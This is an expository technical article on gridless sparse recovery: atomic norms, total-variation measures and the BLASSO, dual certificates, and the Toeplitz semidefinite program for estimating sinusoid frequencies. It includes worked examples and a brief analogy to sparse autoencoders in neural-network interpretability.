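# Gridless Sparse Recovery with Atomic Norms and Continuous Dictionaries

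## Why is a fixed list of atoms a problem when the parameter is continuous?

Gridless sparse recovery is a family of signal-processing methods that explain a measured signal as a sum of a few building blocks, each of which depends on a number that can take any value in a range. For example, a radio receiver picks up a few transmissions, and the user wants to know the angle each one arrived from. Or a microscope records the blurred light of a few fluorescent molecules, and the user wants to know their positions. Earlier sparse methods need a list of candidate values, called a grid, even though the true angles or positions may not be on the list. Gridless methods estimate them without a grid.

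The field calls the building blocks atoms and the set of allowed atoms a dictionary. The signal model is

x = c₁a(θ₁) + c₂a(θ₂) + … + c_K a(θ_K) = Σ c_k a(θ_k).

Here x is the vector of N measurements, a(θ) is the atom with parameter θ, and c_k is the weight of the kth atom. The signal is sparse if K, the number of atoms, is small compared with N. The user knows the formula for a(θ) and has to find K, the parameters and the weights. *Harnessing Sparsity over the Continuum* (Chi and Ferreira Da Costa, 2019) lists radar, wireless channels, microscopy and the timing of spikes in neural recordings among the problems of this form.

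In the standard case, an instrument takes N equally spaced samples of a sum of a few sinusoids with unknown frequencies. The atom for frequency f, in cycles per sample, has the entries e^{i2πfn}/√N for n = 0, 1, …, N−1, where the factor 1/√N gives it length one. With three sinusoids and N = 100, three frequencies and three complex amplitudes determine all hundred complex samples. Direction finding uses the same atoms. The survey *Sparse Methods for Direction-of-Arrival Estimation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) considers a row of antennas half a wavelength apart. A wave arriving at angle θ produces a sinusoid along the row with frequency f = ½ cos θ, so results about sinusoids also apply to angles.

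### Sparse coding with a finite list

Ordinary sparse coding assumes a finite dictionary, which one can write as a matrix A with one atom per column. There are usually more atoms than measurements, so infinitely many coefficient vectors c satisfy x = Ac, and the user wants the one with the fewest nonzero entries. Finding it is NP-hard in general: no known method avoids a search that grows exponentially with the size of the dictionary. The usual substitute is the ℓ1 norm, ‖c‖₁ = Σ|c_j|, which adds up the sizes of the coefficients instead of counting them. With noisy data this gives the lasso:

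minimize ½‖x − Ac‖² + λ‖c‖₁ over c.

The number λ > 0 controls how strongly the problem penalizes using atoms. When the atoms are orthogonal and have length one, the solution takes the correlation of x with each atom, shrinks its magnitude by λ, and sets it to exactly zero if the magnitude is below λ. A penalty on squared coefficients would make weak coefficients smaller but not zero. The shrinkage formula doesn't hold when atoms overlap, but the problem is still convex and can be solved in polynomial time.

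Whether the answer is the right one depends on how much the atoms overlap. The common measure is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-norm atoms. If two atoms are nearly parallel, the data barely distinguish a signal containing one from a signal containing the other. Bajwa and Pezeshki, in *Finite Frames for Sparse Signal Processing*, collect the classical guarantees. Without noise, ℓ1 minimization recovers every signal made of K atoms exactly, provided that

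K < ½(1 + 1/μ).

The same inequality guarantees recovery both by exhaustive search for the sparsest solution and by orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks one atom at a time. For a dictionary with μ = 0.1, the guarantee holds for signals made of up to five atoms.

### A sinusoid halfway between two bins

For tones, the obvious list is the Fourier frequencies 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, which engineers call bins. These N atoms are orthogonal, so μ = 0 and the guarantee is as strong as possible, but it applies only to signals made of these atoms.

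The absolute inner product of two sinusoidal atoms whose frequencies differ by δ is

|sin(πNδ) / (N sin(πδ))|,

the Dirichlet kernel scaled to a peak of one. It vanishes whenever δ is a nonzero whole number of bins, up to N−1, which is why the bins are orthogonal. Now take a single tone halfway between two bins, so that δ = 1/(2N) for each neighbour. For any reasonably large N the inner product is about 2/π, or 0.64. The classic engineering reference on the subject, by harris (1976), in *Windows, Harmonic Analysis, and the Discrete Fourier Transform*, gives the same quantity as a loss of 3.92 decibels. Squaring 0.637 gives 0.405, so the two nearest bins together hold about 81% of the tone's energy.

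The other 19% leaks into all the remaining bins and decays slowly. The next pair of bins holds 9%, and the pair after that about 3%. With N = 100, it takes eight bins to reach 95% of the energy and nearly forty to reach 99%. The lasso does not remove this leakage. If the tone has amplitude 1 and λ = 0.1, the shrinkage rule leaves six atoms, with coefficients of about 0.54, 0.54, 0.11, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.03. None of them matches the signal's single frequency, and the user has no direct way of telling them from six real tones. A plot in *Iterative Broadband Source Localization* (2022) shows the same effect for three real sinusoids and 100 samples. There are 6 nonzero Fourier coefficients when the frequencies sit on the bins, and all 100 are nonzero when they do not.

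A finer grid greatly reduces the mismatch between a tone and its nearest atom but doesn't eliminate it. With ten times as many atoms, neighbours are a tenth of a bin apart, and a tone is at most a twentieth of a bin from the nearest one. At that distance, the nearest atom alone captures more than 99% of the energy, but the leftover still has about 9% of the signal's length. Some leftover remains at every finite spacing because, as Yang and colleagues note, a parameter drawn from a continuum misses the grid with probability one. In *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing* (2010), Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues analysed the effect of such errors on ℓ1 minimization and found that its performance degrades considerably.

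The finer grid also weakens the guarantee. Neighbouring atoms now have inner product 0.984, and with μ = 0.984 the guarantee requires K < 1.008, so it covers only the trivial case of signals made of one atom. Refining the grid by less than a factor of ten doesn't avoid the problem. Covering two atoms requires μ below one third, which means a spacing of about 0.73 bins or more, so halving the original spacing (μ = 0.64) already reduces the guarantee to a single atom.

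The inequality is a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that the lasso fails. It has to hold for every pair of atoms, including two tones a tenth of a bin apart, which no method could separate in realistic noise. Yang and colleagues add that the classical theory counts a small error in the selected atom as a wrong answer, though in direction finding it is usually harmless because the angle is only slightly off. But a fine grid also causes numerical problems. Fannjiang and Liao (2011), in *Coherence-Pattern Guided Compressive Sensing with Unresolved Grids*, took 100 measurements and a grid twenty times finer than the natural resolution, and examined a block of 30 neighbouring atoms. Its condition number, which bounds how strongly errors in the data can be magnified in the coefficients, easily exceeded 10¹⁵. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about sixteen digits, so the individual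 coefficients computed for such a block are almost meaningless.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to drop the list and optimize over the continuum. The dictionary then contains a(f) for every frequency f, so its coherence is arbitrarily close to 1. *Compressed Sensing Off the Grid* (Tang, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2012) proves that a convex method can still recover the frequencies exactly from a random subset of the samples. The method uses the atomic norm, the continuous counterpart of the ℓ1 norm, and succeeds with high probability if the coefficients have random phases and the frequencies are far enough apart. The paper concludes that overlap among all the candidate atoms is no obstacle in itself. Overlap among the atoms in the signal matters more, which is why the result requires separated frequencies, a condition that coherence bounds do not include.

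A more cautious approach is to keep the grid and correct or refine it. What Yang and colleagues call off-grid methods still use grid points but let the true parameter lie away from them. Adaptive refinement, which *Grid-free compressive beamforming* (2015) compares with a continuous formulation, solves the problem on a coarse grid, then adds grid points only in regions where sources appear. This saves a lot of computation, but it does not remove mismatch entirely, and the coarse first pass has to find the right regions.

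Another approach is to add atoms one at a time and then move them. Fannjiang and Liao start from an empty set and pick the atom that correlates best with the unexplained part of the signal, excluding candidates too similar to those already chosen. They then shift each chosen atom within its neighbourhood, holding the others in place, whenever a shift reduces the remaining error. Their version moves atoms along a very fine grid, but the idea doesn't require a grid. They prove that, under a separation condition, a simpler version without the shifting step places each estimate near a different true atom, however fine the grid is.

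Frequencies can be estimated without a grid, as in Prony's root-finding method from 1795 and the subspace methods of the 1970s and 1980s, such as MUSIC and ESPRIT. Yang and colleagues explain that people kept looking for other methods because subspace methods need to know the number of sources, need many repeated measurements, and can break down when the sources are correlated. Sparse methods can work from a single measurement vector without knowing the number of atoms, but the early ones relied on a grid.

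### The same question inside a neural network

A very similar model has become standard in research on how neural networks represent information. At each layer, and for each position in its input (a word in a sentence, say), a network computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Researchers would like to break this vector down into features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French". The usual working assumption, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out in their survey, is that the activation h is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

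h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d.

Feature i has direction w_i, and f_i is its value on the current input. For most features, f_i is usually zero. This is sparse coding with a finite dictionary, written in different notation.

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually orthogonal directions, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others. Sparsity makes this tolerable. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features stored in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and values that are never negative. When only one feature is active, its own direction gives the correct value and the other two give negative readings, so setting negative readings to zero makes recovery exact. When all three are active with equal strength, however, the directions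 cancel and the activation is zero, the same as for an input with no features. This agrees with the coherence bound, which for μ = ½ guarantees recovery only when one atom is active. Shi and colleagues count a set of features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can read every feature back to a stated accuracy.

Researchers have to estimate the directions in a trained network, most commonly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large collection of activations. The SAE learns a finite list of directions, usually many more than the activation has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. It is therefore a form of dictionary learning. A standard SAE computes its coefficients in one pass, by applying a linear map with an offset and setting negative values to zero, instead of solving an optimization problem for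 every signal as the lasso does.

The fixed list is again the limitation, because multiplying a direction by a coefficient changes its length but cannot turn it. This suits a feature that varies only in strength. But if a network represented the hour of the day as a position on a circle, changing the hour would change the vector's direction and leave its length the same, so no single entry in the list could represent every hour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point to growing evidence that many concepts lie on curves or surfaces of this kind, while work with SAEs often assumes independent linear directions.

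One value of one concept may be spread over several SAE dictionary entries that look like separate features, much as a half-bin tone is spread over several Fourier bins. The analogy is inexact because an SAE's directions are learned during training and need not be evenly spaced. A few might span the whole circle, or many might each cover a short arc. A more serious difference is that an engineer with a row of antennas knows the formula for a(θ) from physics and only has to find θ, while someone studying a network doesn't know the shape of the curve or, in most cases, whether there is one. Should an SAE, which has a learned but finite list of atoms, cover a continuously varying concept with many fixed directions, or treat it as a single atom a(θ) whose parameter has to be estimated along with its weight?

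## What is the atomic norm, and why does minimizing it select few atoms?

The lasso penalty ‖c‖₁ depends on the coefficient vector c, which has one entry for each atom on the list. With a continuous dictionary, that vector would need an entry for every value of θ. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) instead defines the penalty on the signal x itself, using only the shape of the set of atoms.

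Let 𝒜 be a set of atoms, finite or infinite. Its convex hull, conv(𝒜), consists of all weighted averages of atoms, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The atomic norm of x is the factor by which one has to scale the hull for it to just reach x:

‖x‖_𝒜 = inf{t > 0 : x ∈ t·conv(𝒜)}.

Convex analysis calls a function of this kind a gauge. If x is t times a weighted average of atoms, then x is also a sum of atoms whose weights add up to t, so the same quantity is

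‖x‖_𝒜 = inf{Σ c_k : x = Σ c_k a_k, c_k ≥ 0, a_k ∈ 𝒜}.

The atomic norm is therefore the smallest total weight with which one can build x out of atoms.

The weights in this formula can't be negative, so any sign has to be part of the atom. The gauge is a true norm if 𝒜 contains −a whenever it contains a. For sinusoids with complex amplitudes, Chi and Ferreira Da Costa include e^{iφ}a(θ) in 𝒜 for every phase φ. An atom's weight is then |c_k|, and the atomic norm is the smallest possible value of Σ|c_k|.

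### Three norms that were already in use

If the atoms are the coordinate vectors and their negatives, there is only one way to build x without using both a vector and its negative, and its total weight is Σ|x_i|, the ℓ1 norm.

Now suppose the atoms are all rank-one matrices whose squared entries sum to one. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a combination of these atoms with the smallest possible sum of coefficients, so the atomic norm is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Minimizing it is a standard way to recover a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. This dictionary is already a continuum, since its atoms vary smoothly.

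Rao, Recht and Nowak (2012), in *Signal Recovery in Unions of Subspaces with Applications to Compressive Imaging*, take a list of known subspaces and use as atoms all the unit vectors that lie in any of them. If K_i is a matrix whose columns are an orthonormal basis of the ith subspace, the atomic norm is

‖x‖_𝒜 = min Σ‖α_i‖ over all ways of writing x = Σ K_i α_i.

This is because we can always merge several atoms from the same subspace into one, and by the triangle inequality this never raises the total weight. The result is the group-lasso norm, which statisticians call the latent group lasso when the subspaces overlap. Suppose x has four coordinates and the groups are the first two and the last two. Then (3, 4, 0, 0) has group norm 5 and (3, 0, 4, 0) has group norm 7, while both have ℓ1 norm 7. The group norm favours signals that use few groups, but it does not favour zeros inside a group.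 Some of the neural-network methods discussed later use the same kind of block sparsity.

Knowing the groups also reduces the number of measurements needed. For a signal of length p that lies in k subspaces of dimension at most B, Rao and colleagues need roughly k log p + kB random measurements, while a lasso that ignores the groups needs roughly kB log p.

### From a polygon to a circle

Place N atoms evenly around the unit circle in a plane, so that their convex hull is a regular polygon with N corners. Let x be the unit vector midway between two neighbouring atoms, each at an angle of π/N from it. By symmetry the two atoms get the same weight c. Their sum has length 2cos(π/N), so c = 1/(2cos(π/N)) and the total weight is

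‖x‖_𝒜 = 1/cos(π/N).

This is 1.414 for N = 4 and 1.051 for N = 10. A unit vector that coincides with an atom has atomic norm 1, so with four atoms the norm is 41% higher midway between two atoms. The excess is about π²/(2N²), so doubling the number of atoms cuts it to about a quarter, and with a hundred atoms it is 0.05%. However large N is, though, x still lies in the middle of an edge, so representing it takes the atoms at both ends.

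If the dictionary is the whole unit circle, its convex hull is the unit disk, and x is itself an atom, so its atomic norm is 1. The atomic norm of any vector is then its Euclidean length. *The Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Norm* (2014) notes this for the set of all unit vectors in any number of dimensions.

On the circle, minimizing the total weight can fail to recover the original atoms. The atoms at 0° and 90°, each with weight 1, sum to a vector of length √2 at 45°. The decomposition with the smallest total weight is therefore a single atom at 45° with weight 1.414, not the original pair, whose total weight is 2. No other method could do better without further information, because a vector in a plane has two coordinates and a pair of weighted atoms has four unknowns. For a circle in a plane, the continuous dictionary is equivalent to one two-dimensional group in the group lasso. Sinusoidal atoms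 are different because the curve they trace bends through all N dimensions of the measurement space, which makes it possible to tell several of them apart.

### Corners, faces and a finite number of atoms

In many applications, we have only linear measurements y = Φx and look for the signal with the smallest atomic norm that agrees with them. This is like inflating the hull until it first touches the set of signals consistent with the data. The hull's corners are atoms, and its low-dimensional faces consist of combinations of a few atoms. The hull is sharpest at these corners and faces, so it is more likely to touch the set there than in the middle of a large flat face.

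Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that the true signal is the unique solution exactly when every change that leaves the measurements unaltered increases the atomic norm. This condition is easier to meet when the signal lies at a corner or on a small face of the norm ball, because few directions there avoid an increase. For the ℓ1 norm and random Gaussian measurements, they find that about 2s log(p/s) + 5s/4 measurements are enough to recover a vector with s nonzero entries out of p, with high probability. For ten nonzero entries out of a thousand, that is about 105 measurements.

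They also argue that the atomic norm is in some sense the best convex penalty for this purpose. A penalty should have the same value at every atom, so that no atom is penalized more than another. If it is also convex, it cannot rise above that value on the line segment between two atoms. Every such penalty therefore fails to increase when moving from one atom toward another. The atomic norm adds no other directions of this kind, so it makes a single atom as easy to recover as any such penalty can. The argument compares penalties only at the atoms themselves, so I find no comparable ranking in it for signals made of two or more atoms.

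By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a convex hull in n real dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the original set. So if the set of atoms is closed and bounded, at least one decomposition of x with the smallest total weight uses finitely many atoms. We can reduce the number of atoms to at most n. Suppose that this minimal decomposition has more than n atoms a_k, all with positive weights c_k. More than n vectors in n dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers d_k, not all zero, with Σ d_k a_k = 0. Changing each weight from c_k to c_k + t·d_k leaves x unchanged and changes the total weight by tΣd_k. If Σd_k were not zero, a small t of the right sign would lower the total, contradicting minimality. So Σd_k = 0, and we can increase t without changing the total until some weight reaches zero, which removes its atom. Repeating this leaves at most n atoms.

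In *On Representer Theorems and Convex Regularization*, Boyer, Chambolle and colleagues (2018) prove a much more general version, in which some solution has at most m atoms when there are m real measurements. They credit the first theorem of this kind to Zuhovickii and trace the underlying problem back to at least the 1940s.

A finite number of atoms can still be large. A hundred complex samples contain 200 real numbers, so the theorem would allow 200 atoms for a signal made of three tones. It also guarantees only that some solution has finitely many atoms. *Super-resolution by means of Beurling minimal extrapolation* (2016) gives an example with another solution that has no individual atoms, because its weight is spread so that no single parameter value carries any.

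### Weights as a measure, and the BLASSO

Spread-out weight of this kind requires a more general description than a list of coefficients. A measure μ assigns an amount of weight, possibly negative or complex, to each set of parameter values. An atom at θ_k with coefficient c_k corresponds to a point mass, and the signal is

x = ∫ a(θ) dμ(θ).

The total variation ‖μ‖_TV is the largest total you can get by cutting the range of θ into pieces and adding up the absolute weights of the pieces. (Image processing uses the same name for a different quantity, the sum of the jumps between neighbouring pixels.) For finitely many point masses, it equals Σ|c_k|. Finding the atomic norm of x is therefore the same problem as finding the measure that produces x with the smallest total variation. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa note that the literature uses both descriptions.

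Using a measure μ helps because x depends on it linearly. The signal depends nonlinearly on the parameters θ_k, so fitting them directly can get stuck in a poor local minimum. With μ as the unknown, moving an atom means removing weight in one place and adding it in another. The problem is then convex, although the unknown is infinite-dimensional.

With noisy data, one allows some error in the fit:

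minimize ½‖x − ∫ a(θ) dμ(θ)‖² + λ‖μ‖_TV over μ.

This is the BLASSO, short for Beurling lasso. Azaïs, De Castro and Gamboa (2013) chose the name in *Spike detection from inaccurate samplings*, by analogy with the lasso. If μ is restricted to point masses on a grid, the BLASSO reduces to the ordinary lasso.

*Support Localization and the Fisher Metric for off-the-grid Sparse Regularization* (2018) credits De Castro and Gamboa with proposing to minimize squared error plus the norm of a measure. However, the main problem in their *Exact Reconstruction using Beurling Minimal Extrapolation* (2011) is the noiseless one, which minimizes total variation subject to matching the data exactly. Bredies and Pikkarainen had already studied the version with squared error in *Inverse problems in spaces of measures* (2010). They were motivated by people applying results about finite lists to continuous problems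 without justification, even though it seemed to work. They prove that a minimizer always exists, and that it is unique if different measures always produce different data. That condition cannot hold when a finite number of samples has to determine a measure on a continuum, so uniqueness in that case needs a different argument.

### The dual certificate

A single well-chosen vector can prove that no other decomposition of x has a smaller sum of coefficient magnitudes Σ |c_k| than a proposed decomposition x = Σ c_k a(θ_k), without a search through all the alternatives.

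Take any vector p with as many entries as x, and define the function

q(θ) = ⟨a(θ), p⟩,

where the inner product conjugates its first argument. The largest value of |q(θ)| over all θ is the dual norm of p. For coordinate atoms it is the largest absolute entry of p, and for rank-one matrices it is the largest singular value. For the group lasso, Rao and colleagues show that it is the length of the longest projection of p onto any of the subspaces.

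The vector p is a dual certificate for the proposed decomposition, and q is the corresponding certificate function, if

- q(θ_k) = c_k/|c_k| at each proposed parameter, which for real coefficients is the sign of c_k;
- |q(θ)| < 1 at every other θ.

To see that this proves optimality, let x = Σ d_j a(φ_j) be any other decomposition. Then, writing d̄_j for the complex conjugate of d_j,

Σ|c_k| = Re⟨x, p⟩ = Re Σ d̄_j q(φ_j) ≤ Σ|d_j||q(φ_j)| ≤ Σ|d_j|.

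The first equality holds because q matches the sign of every c_k, and the second comes from substituting the other decomposition for x. So no decomposition has a smaller total weight. The same proof works for measures, with integrals in place of the sums.

The argument so far only needs |q| ≤ 1, but uniqueness depends on the strict inequality. If some φ_j with a nonzero coefficient were not among the θ_k, the last step would be strict, and the other decomposition would have a larger sum of coefficient magnitudes. Every decomposition that achieves the minimum must therefore use only the θ_k, though its coefficients could still differ. The coefficients are also unique if the atoms a(θ₁), …, a(θ_K) are linearly independent. Any N or fewer sinusoids with distinct frequencies are independent, but atoms in other dictionaries may not be. De Castro and Gamboa give an example with only one measurement,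 where each atom is a single number that equals 1 at two parameter values and is smaller in magnitude everywhere else. With p = 1, the function q meets both conditions for positive coefficients at those two values. But the measurement determines only the sum of the coefficients, so every way of dividing that sum into nonnegative coefficients is a solution.

For the polygon, with x midway between two neighbouring atoms, let p = x/cos(π/N). The inner product of p with each of those two atoms is 1, and with every other atom it is smaller, because the other atoms are at larger angles from x. Since ⟨x, p⟩ = 1/cos(π/N), no combination of atoms that gives x can have a smaller sum of coefficients than the one found above. On the full circle, q(θ) is a cosine with amplitude ‖p‖. It has one peak per turn, so it cannot equal 1 at both 0° and 90° while staying at or below 1 in between, and minimizing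 the atomic norm therefore could not return those two atoms.

Azaïs and colleagues state that the true measure solves the noiseless problem if and only if it has a certificate in the weaker sense, with |q| ≤ 1. Without one, the minimization returns a different measure even when the data have no noise. For sinusoids, whether a certificate exists depends largely on how far apart the frequencies are.

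The BLASSO has a similar test. Let r be the part of the data that the solution leaves unexplained. Bredies and Pikkarainen show that a measure is optimal exactly when the correlation ⟨a(θ), r⟩ is at most λ in size everywhere and equals λ times the sign of the weight wherever the measure has weight. So r/λ plays the role of p. In the earlier example of a tone halfway between two Fourier bins, with amplitude 1 and λ = 0.1, the lasso left six atoms. The BLASSO returns one atom at the correct frequency, which removes the leakage, though the weight is still shrunk to 0.9. The residual is then 0.1 times the tone, and its correlation with the atom at any other frequency is below 0.1.

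Certificates are usually not unique. *Exact Support Recovery for Sparse Spikes Deconvolution* (2013) selects the one whose p has the smallest norm and shows that, for noiseless data, the BLASSO's certificates converge to it as λ goes to zero.

One can also search for p without having a decomposition in hand, by solving the dual problem:

maximize Re⟨x, p⟩ subject to |⟨a(θ), p⟩| ≤ 1 for all θ.

Its maximum equals the atomic norm of x. *Grid-free compressive beamforming* uses the solution to locate sound sources, which lie at angles where |q| reaches 1. The unknown p has only N entries, but there is a constraint for every θ. For sinusoids, a formulation with Toeplitz matrices replaces these infinitely many constraints with a single condition on a finite matrix. A Toeplitz matrix has constant entries along each diagonal.

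## How can infinitely many atoms be handled by a finite semidefinite program?

For N equally spaced samples of a sum of sinusoids, Tang and colleagues compute the atomic norm by minimizing over one Toeplitz matrix T and one number t. Their atoms have length √N. With atoms of length one, as here, the problem is

minimize ½ tr(T) + ½ t subject to M ⪰ 0,

where M is the matrix

```
M = [ T    x ]
    [ x*   t ]
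```

M has N + 1 rows and columns. The upper right block is the signal x, written as a column, and the lower left block x* is its conjugate transpose. The block T is Hermitian, meaning it equals its conjugate transpose. Because T is also Toeplitz, its first column determines all of it, so it has N unknown entries instead of N². At the solution, T encodes the frequencies and the sizes of their weights, but not the phases, and the corner entry t is the total weight. The trace tr(T) is the sum of T's diagonal entries.

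The condition M ⪰ 0 means that M is positive semidefinite, that is, v*Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently, M has no negative eigenvalues. A problem with a linear objective and a condition of this kind is called a semidefinite program. It is convex, and general-purpose software can solve it.

### From atoms to a matrix and back

The proof that the minimum equals the atomic norm starts with any decomposition x = Σ c_k a(f_k). Let T = Σ |c_k| a(f_k)a(f_k)* and t = Σ |c_k|. The entry of a(f)a(f)* in row m and column n is e^{i2πf(m−n)}/N, which depends only on m − n, so T is Toeplitz. Let s_k = c_k/|c_k| be the phase of each weight, and let u_k be the vector s_k a(f_k) with a 1 appended. Then M = Σ |c_k| u_k u_k*, which is positive semidefinite because each term is. The atoms have length one, so tr(T) = Σ |c_k| = t, and the objective is also Σ |c_k|. This holds for every decomposition,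 so the minimum of the program is at most ‖x‖_𝒜.

In the other direction, we have to get from a Toeplitz matrix back to frequencies. A classical result, the Carathéodory–Fejér–Pisarenko or Vandermonde decomposition, states that every positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix of rank r has the form

T = Σ d_k a(f_k)a(f_k)*, with r distinct frequencies and every d_k > 0.

There is a short proof. Any positive semidefinite matrix of rank r is a table of inner products, so there are vectors b_0, …, b_{N−1} in r dimensions with T_{mn} = b_n*b_m. Because T is Toeplitz, moving every index up by one leaves these inner products unchanged. Two lists of vectors with the same inner products differ only by a rotation, so a single unitary matrix U (a complex rotation) takes b_0 to b_1, b_1 to b_2, and so on. Hence b_m = U^m b_0. In the basis of its eigenvectors, U just multiplies the kth coordinate by some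 e^{i2πf_k}. If β_k is the kth coordinate of b_0, then

T_{mn} = Σ |β_k|² e^{i2πf_k(m−n)},

which is the required sum with d_k = N|β_k|². Fewer than r distinct frequencies would give T a lower rank.

Now suppose T, x and t satisfy M ⪰ 0, with x not zero. Then T is itself positive semidefinite, so it has such a decomposition. The condition on M also forces x to be a combination of the same atoms, x = Σ w_k a(f_k). These atoms are linearly independent, so some vector v satisfies ⟨a(f_k), v⟩ = w_k/|w_k| for every k (or 1 where w_k = 0). For positive t, M ⪰ 0 is equivalent to T − xx*/t ⪰ 0. Applied to v, this gives

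tr(T) = Σ d_k = v*Tv ≥ |⟨x, v⟩|²/t = (Σ |w_k|)²/t.

An average of two positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

½ tr(T) + ½ t ≥ √(t·tr(T)) ≥ Σ |w_k| ≥ ‖x‖_𝒜.

The minimum is therefore also at least ‖x‖_𝒜, which completes the proof.

If T has rank below N, its frequencies are unique and easy to find. Any vector v with Tv = 0 satisfies Σ d_k |⟨a(f_k), v⟩|² = 0, so the polynomial whose coefficients are the conjugates of v's entries has a root at each e^{i2πf_k}. The roots that all such polynomials share give the frequencies. A full-rank T has infinitely many decompositions.

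The rank of T is the number of atoms. Tang and colleagues show that minimizing rank(T) under the same matrix condition would give the smallest number of atoms, but this minimization problem is not convex. The semidefinite program replaces the rank with the trace, just as nuclear norm minimization does for low-rank matrices.

### Two frequencies in four samples

Take N = 4 and x = (1, 2, 1, 2). The atoms at frequencies 0 and ½ are ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, −1, 1, −1), so x = 3a(0) − a(½). The recipe above gives T = 3a(0)a(0)* + a(½)a(½)* and t = 4:

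```
    [ 1   ½   1   ½ | 1 ]
    [ ½   1   ½   1 | 2 ]
M = [ 1   ½   1   ½ | 1 ]
    [ ½   1   ½   1 | 2 ]
    [ 1   2   1   2 | 4 ]
```

The trace of T is 4, so the objective is 4, which equals the sum of the absolute weights. The certificate below proves that no smaller value is possible.

A solver is given only x and must find T. The frequencies can then be recovered from two vectors that T maps to zero, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The corresponding polynomials, 1 − z² and z − z³, have the common roots z = 1 and z = −1, which correspond to the frequencies 0 and ½. Solving x = w₁a(0) + w₂a(½) then gives the weights 3 and −1.

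These two frequencies are Fourier bins, but the method doesn't require them to be. Multiplying the nth sample by e^{i2πn/8} moves the frequencies to 1/8 and 5/8, each midway between two bins. The entries of T are multiplied by matching phase factors, and the atomic norm is still 4.

Without the Toeplitz condition, T in this example could be any positive semidefinite matrix. Every unit vector would then count as an atom, so the minimum would be the Euclidean length of x, √10 ≈ 3.16.

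### Reading the frequencies from the dual

In the dual problem, the certificate function q must satisfy |q(f)| ≤ 1 at every frequency f. When the atoms are sinusoids, q is a trigonometric polynomial, a sum of the terms p_n e^{−i2πfn}/√N. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa explain how one matrix condition can replace these infinitely many inequalities.

Let H be a Hermitian matrix whose main diagonal sums to N and whose other diagonals each sum to zero. Then a(f)*Ha(f) = 1 for every f, because the entries on each diagonal multiply the same power of e^{i2πf}. Since |q(f)|² = a(f)*pp*a(f), |q(f)| ≤ 1 for every f whenever H − pp* ⪰ 0.

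Such an H always exists if the bound holds. In that case 1 − |q(f)|² is a trigonometric polynomial in one variable that is never negative, and the Fejér–Riesz theorem lets us write it as |⟨a(f), r⟩|² for some vector r. The matrix H = pp* + rr* then meets all the conditions. The dual program is therefore

maximize Re⟨x, p⟩ subject to

```
[ H    p ]
[ p*   1 ]  ⪰ 0,
```

with the diagonals of H summing to N, 0, 0, …, 0.

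For x = (1, 2, 1, 2), one solution is p = (0, 1, 0, 1). It gives |q(f)| = |cos 2πf|, which reaches 1 only at the frequencies 0 and ½. The matching r is (1, 0, −1, 0), with |⟨a(f), r⟩| = |sin 2πf|, so in this case the matrix condition is the identity cos² + sin² = 1. The dual objective Re⟨x, p⟩ = 4 equals the primal value, which proves that the decomposition is optimal.

Most solvers return p along with the primal solution. The user evaluates |q| at many frequencies with a fast Fourier transform, finds where it reaches 1, and solves a linear system for the weights.

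Tang and colleagues warn that |q| may also reach 1 at frequencies that are not in the signal. In the example, p = (0, 2, 0, 0) also gives the optimal value, 4, but |q| = 1 at every frequency, so the plot can't show which ones are in the signal. They prove that if |q| reaches 1 only at the true frequencies for some optimal solution, it does so for every solution in the relative interior of the optimal set. Standard interior-point solvers, which approach the optimum from inside the allowed region, converge to a solution in that relative interior.

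### Missing samples and several signals

If some samples are missing, their entries in x become additional unknowns in M, and the solver chooses values for them that minimize the atomic norm. In the dual, p must be zero at the missing positions. Suppose the first sample of (1, 2, 1, 2) is missing. The certificate (0, 1, 0, 1) is already zero there, and the two atoms are still independent on the other three samples, so the program recovers the missing 1 exactly.

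If the third sample is missing as well, the same p is still valid, but recovery fails. The remaining data, 2 and 2, also fit 4a(0) = (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same atomic norm of 4. The atoms must be independent on the observed samples. Tang and colleagues check independence only on the full set of samples, so their statement of the certificate does not rule out this degenerate case. Their theorem for random samples, which requires well-separated frequencies, concerns far less degenerate data.

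Several signals often share frequencies but have different weights, such as successive snapshots from one row of antennas. *Joint Sparsity Recovery for Spectral Compressed Sensing* (Chi, 2013) stacks L such signals as the columns of a matrix X and uses the atoms a(f)b*, where b is any unit vector with L entries. The atomic norm then sums, over frequencies, the Euclidean norm of the L weights at each frequency. This is the group lasso with one group for every point of a continuum. In the semidefinite program, X replaces x, an L × L matrix W replaces t, and tr(W) replaces t in the objective. The certificate becomes a vector of L polynomials whose Euclidean norm must be at most 1 at every frequency.

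Chi tested this on signals of 64 samples, 32 of them observed, with random frequencies at least 1/64 apart. For a given number of frequencies, exact recovery became more common as the number of signals rose from one to three. In one case with ten frequencies, recovery was exact with either one or three signals, but the peaks of the certificate were much easier to locate with three. The corresponding group lasso on a grid never recovered the signals exactly, even with four times as many grid points as samples. Chi does not prove that a certificate exists, so the evidence that several signals help comes from these simulations.

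### What is special about sinusoids

Moving one sample ahead multiplies a sinusoid of frequency f by e^{i2πf}, wherever one starts. The matrices a(f)a(f)* are therefore all Toeplitz, which gives the first half of the proof. The second half needs the converse, that every positive semidefinite Toeplitz matrix is a sum of such matrices. Ferreira Da Costa and Dai (2017), in *Low Dimensional Atomic Norm Representations in Line Spectral Estimation*, also attribute the exact program to this link between complex exponentials and Toeplitz matrices.

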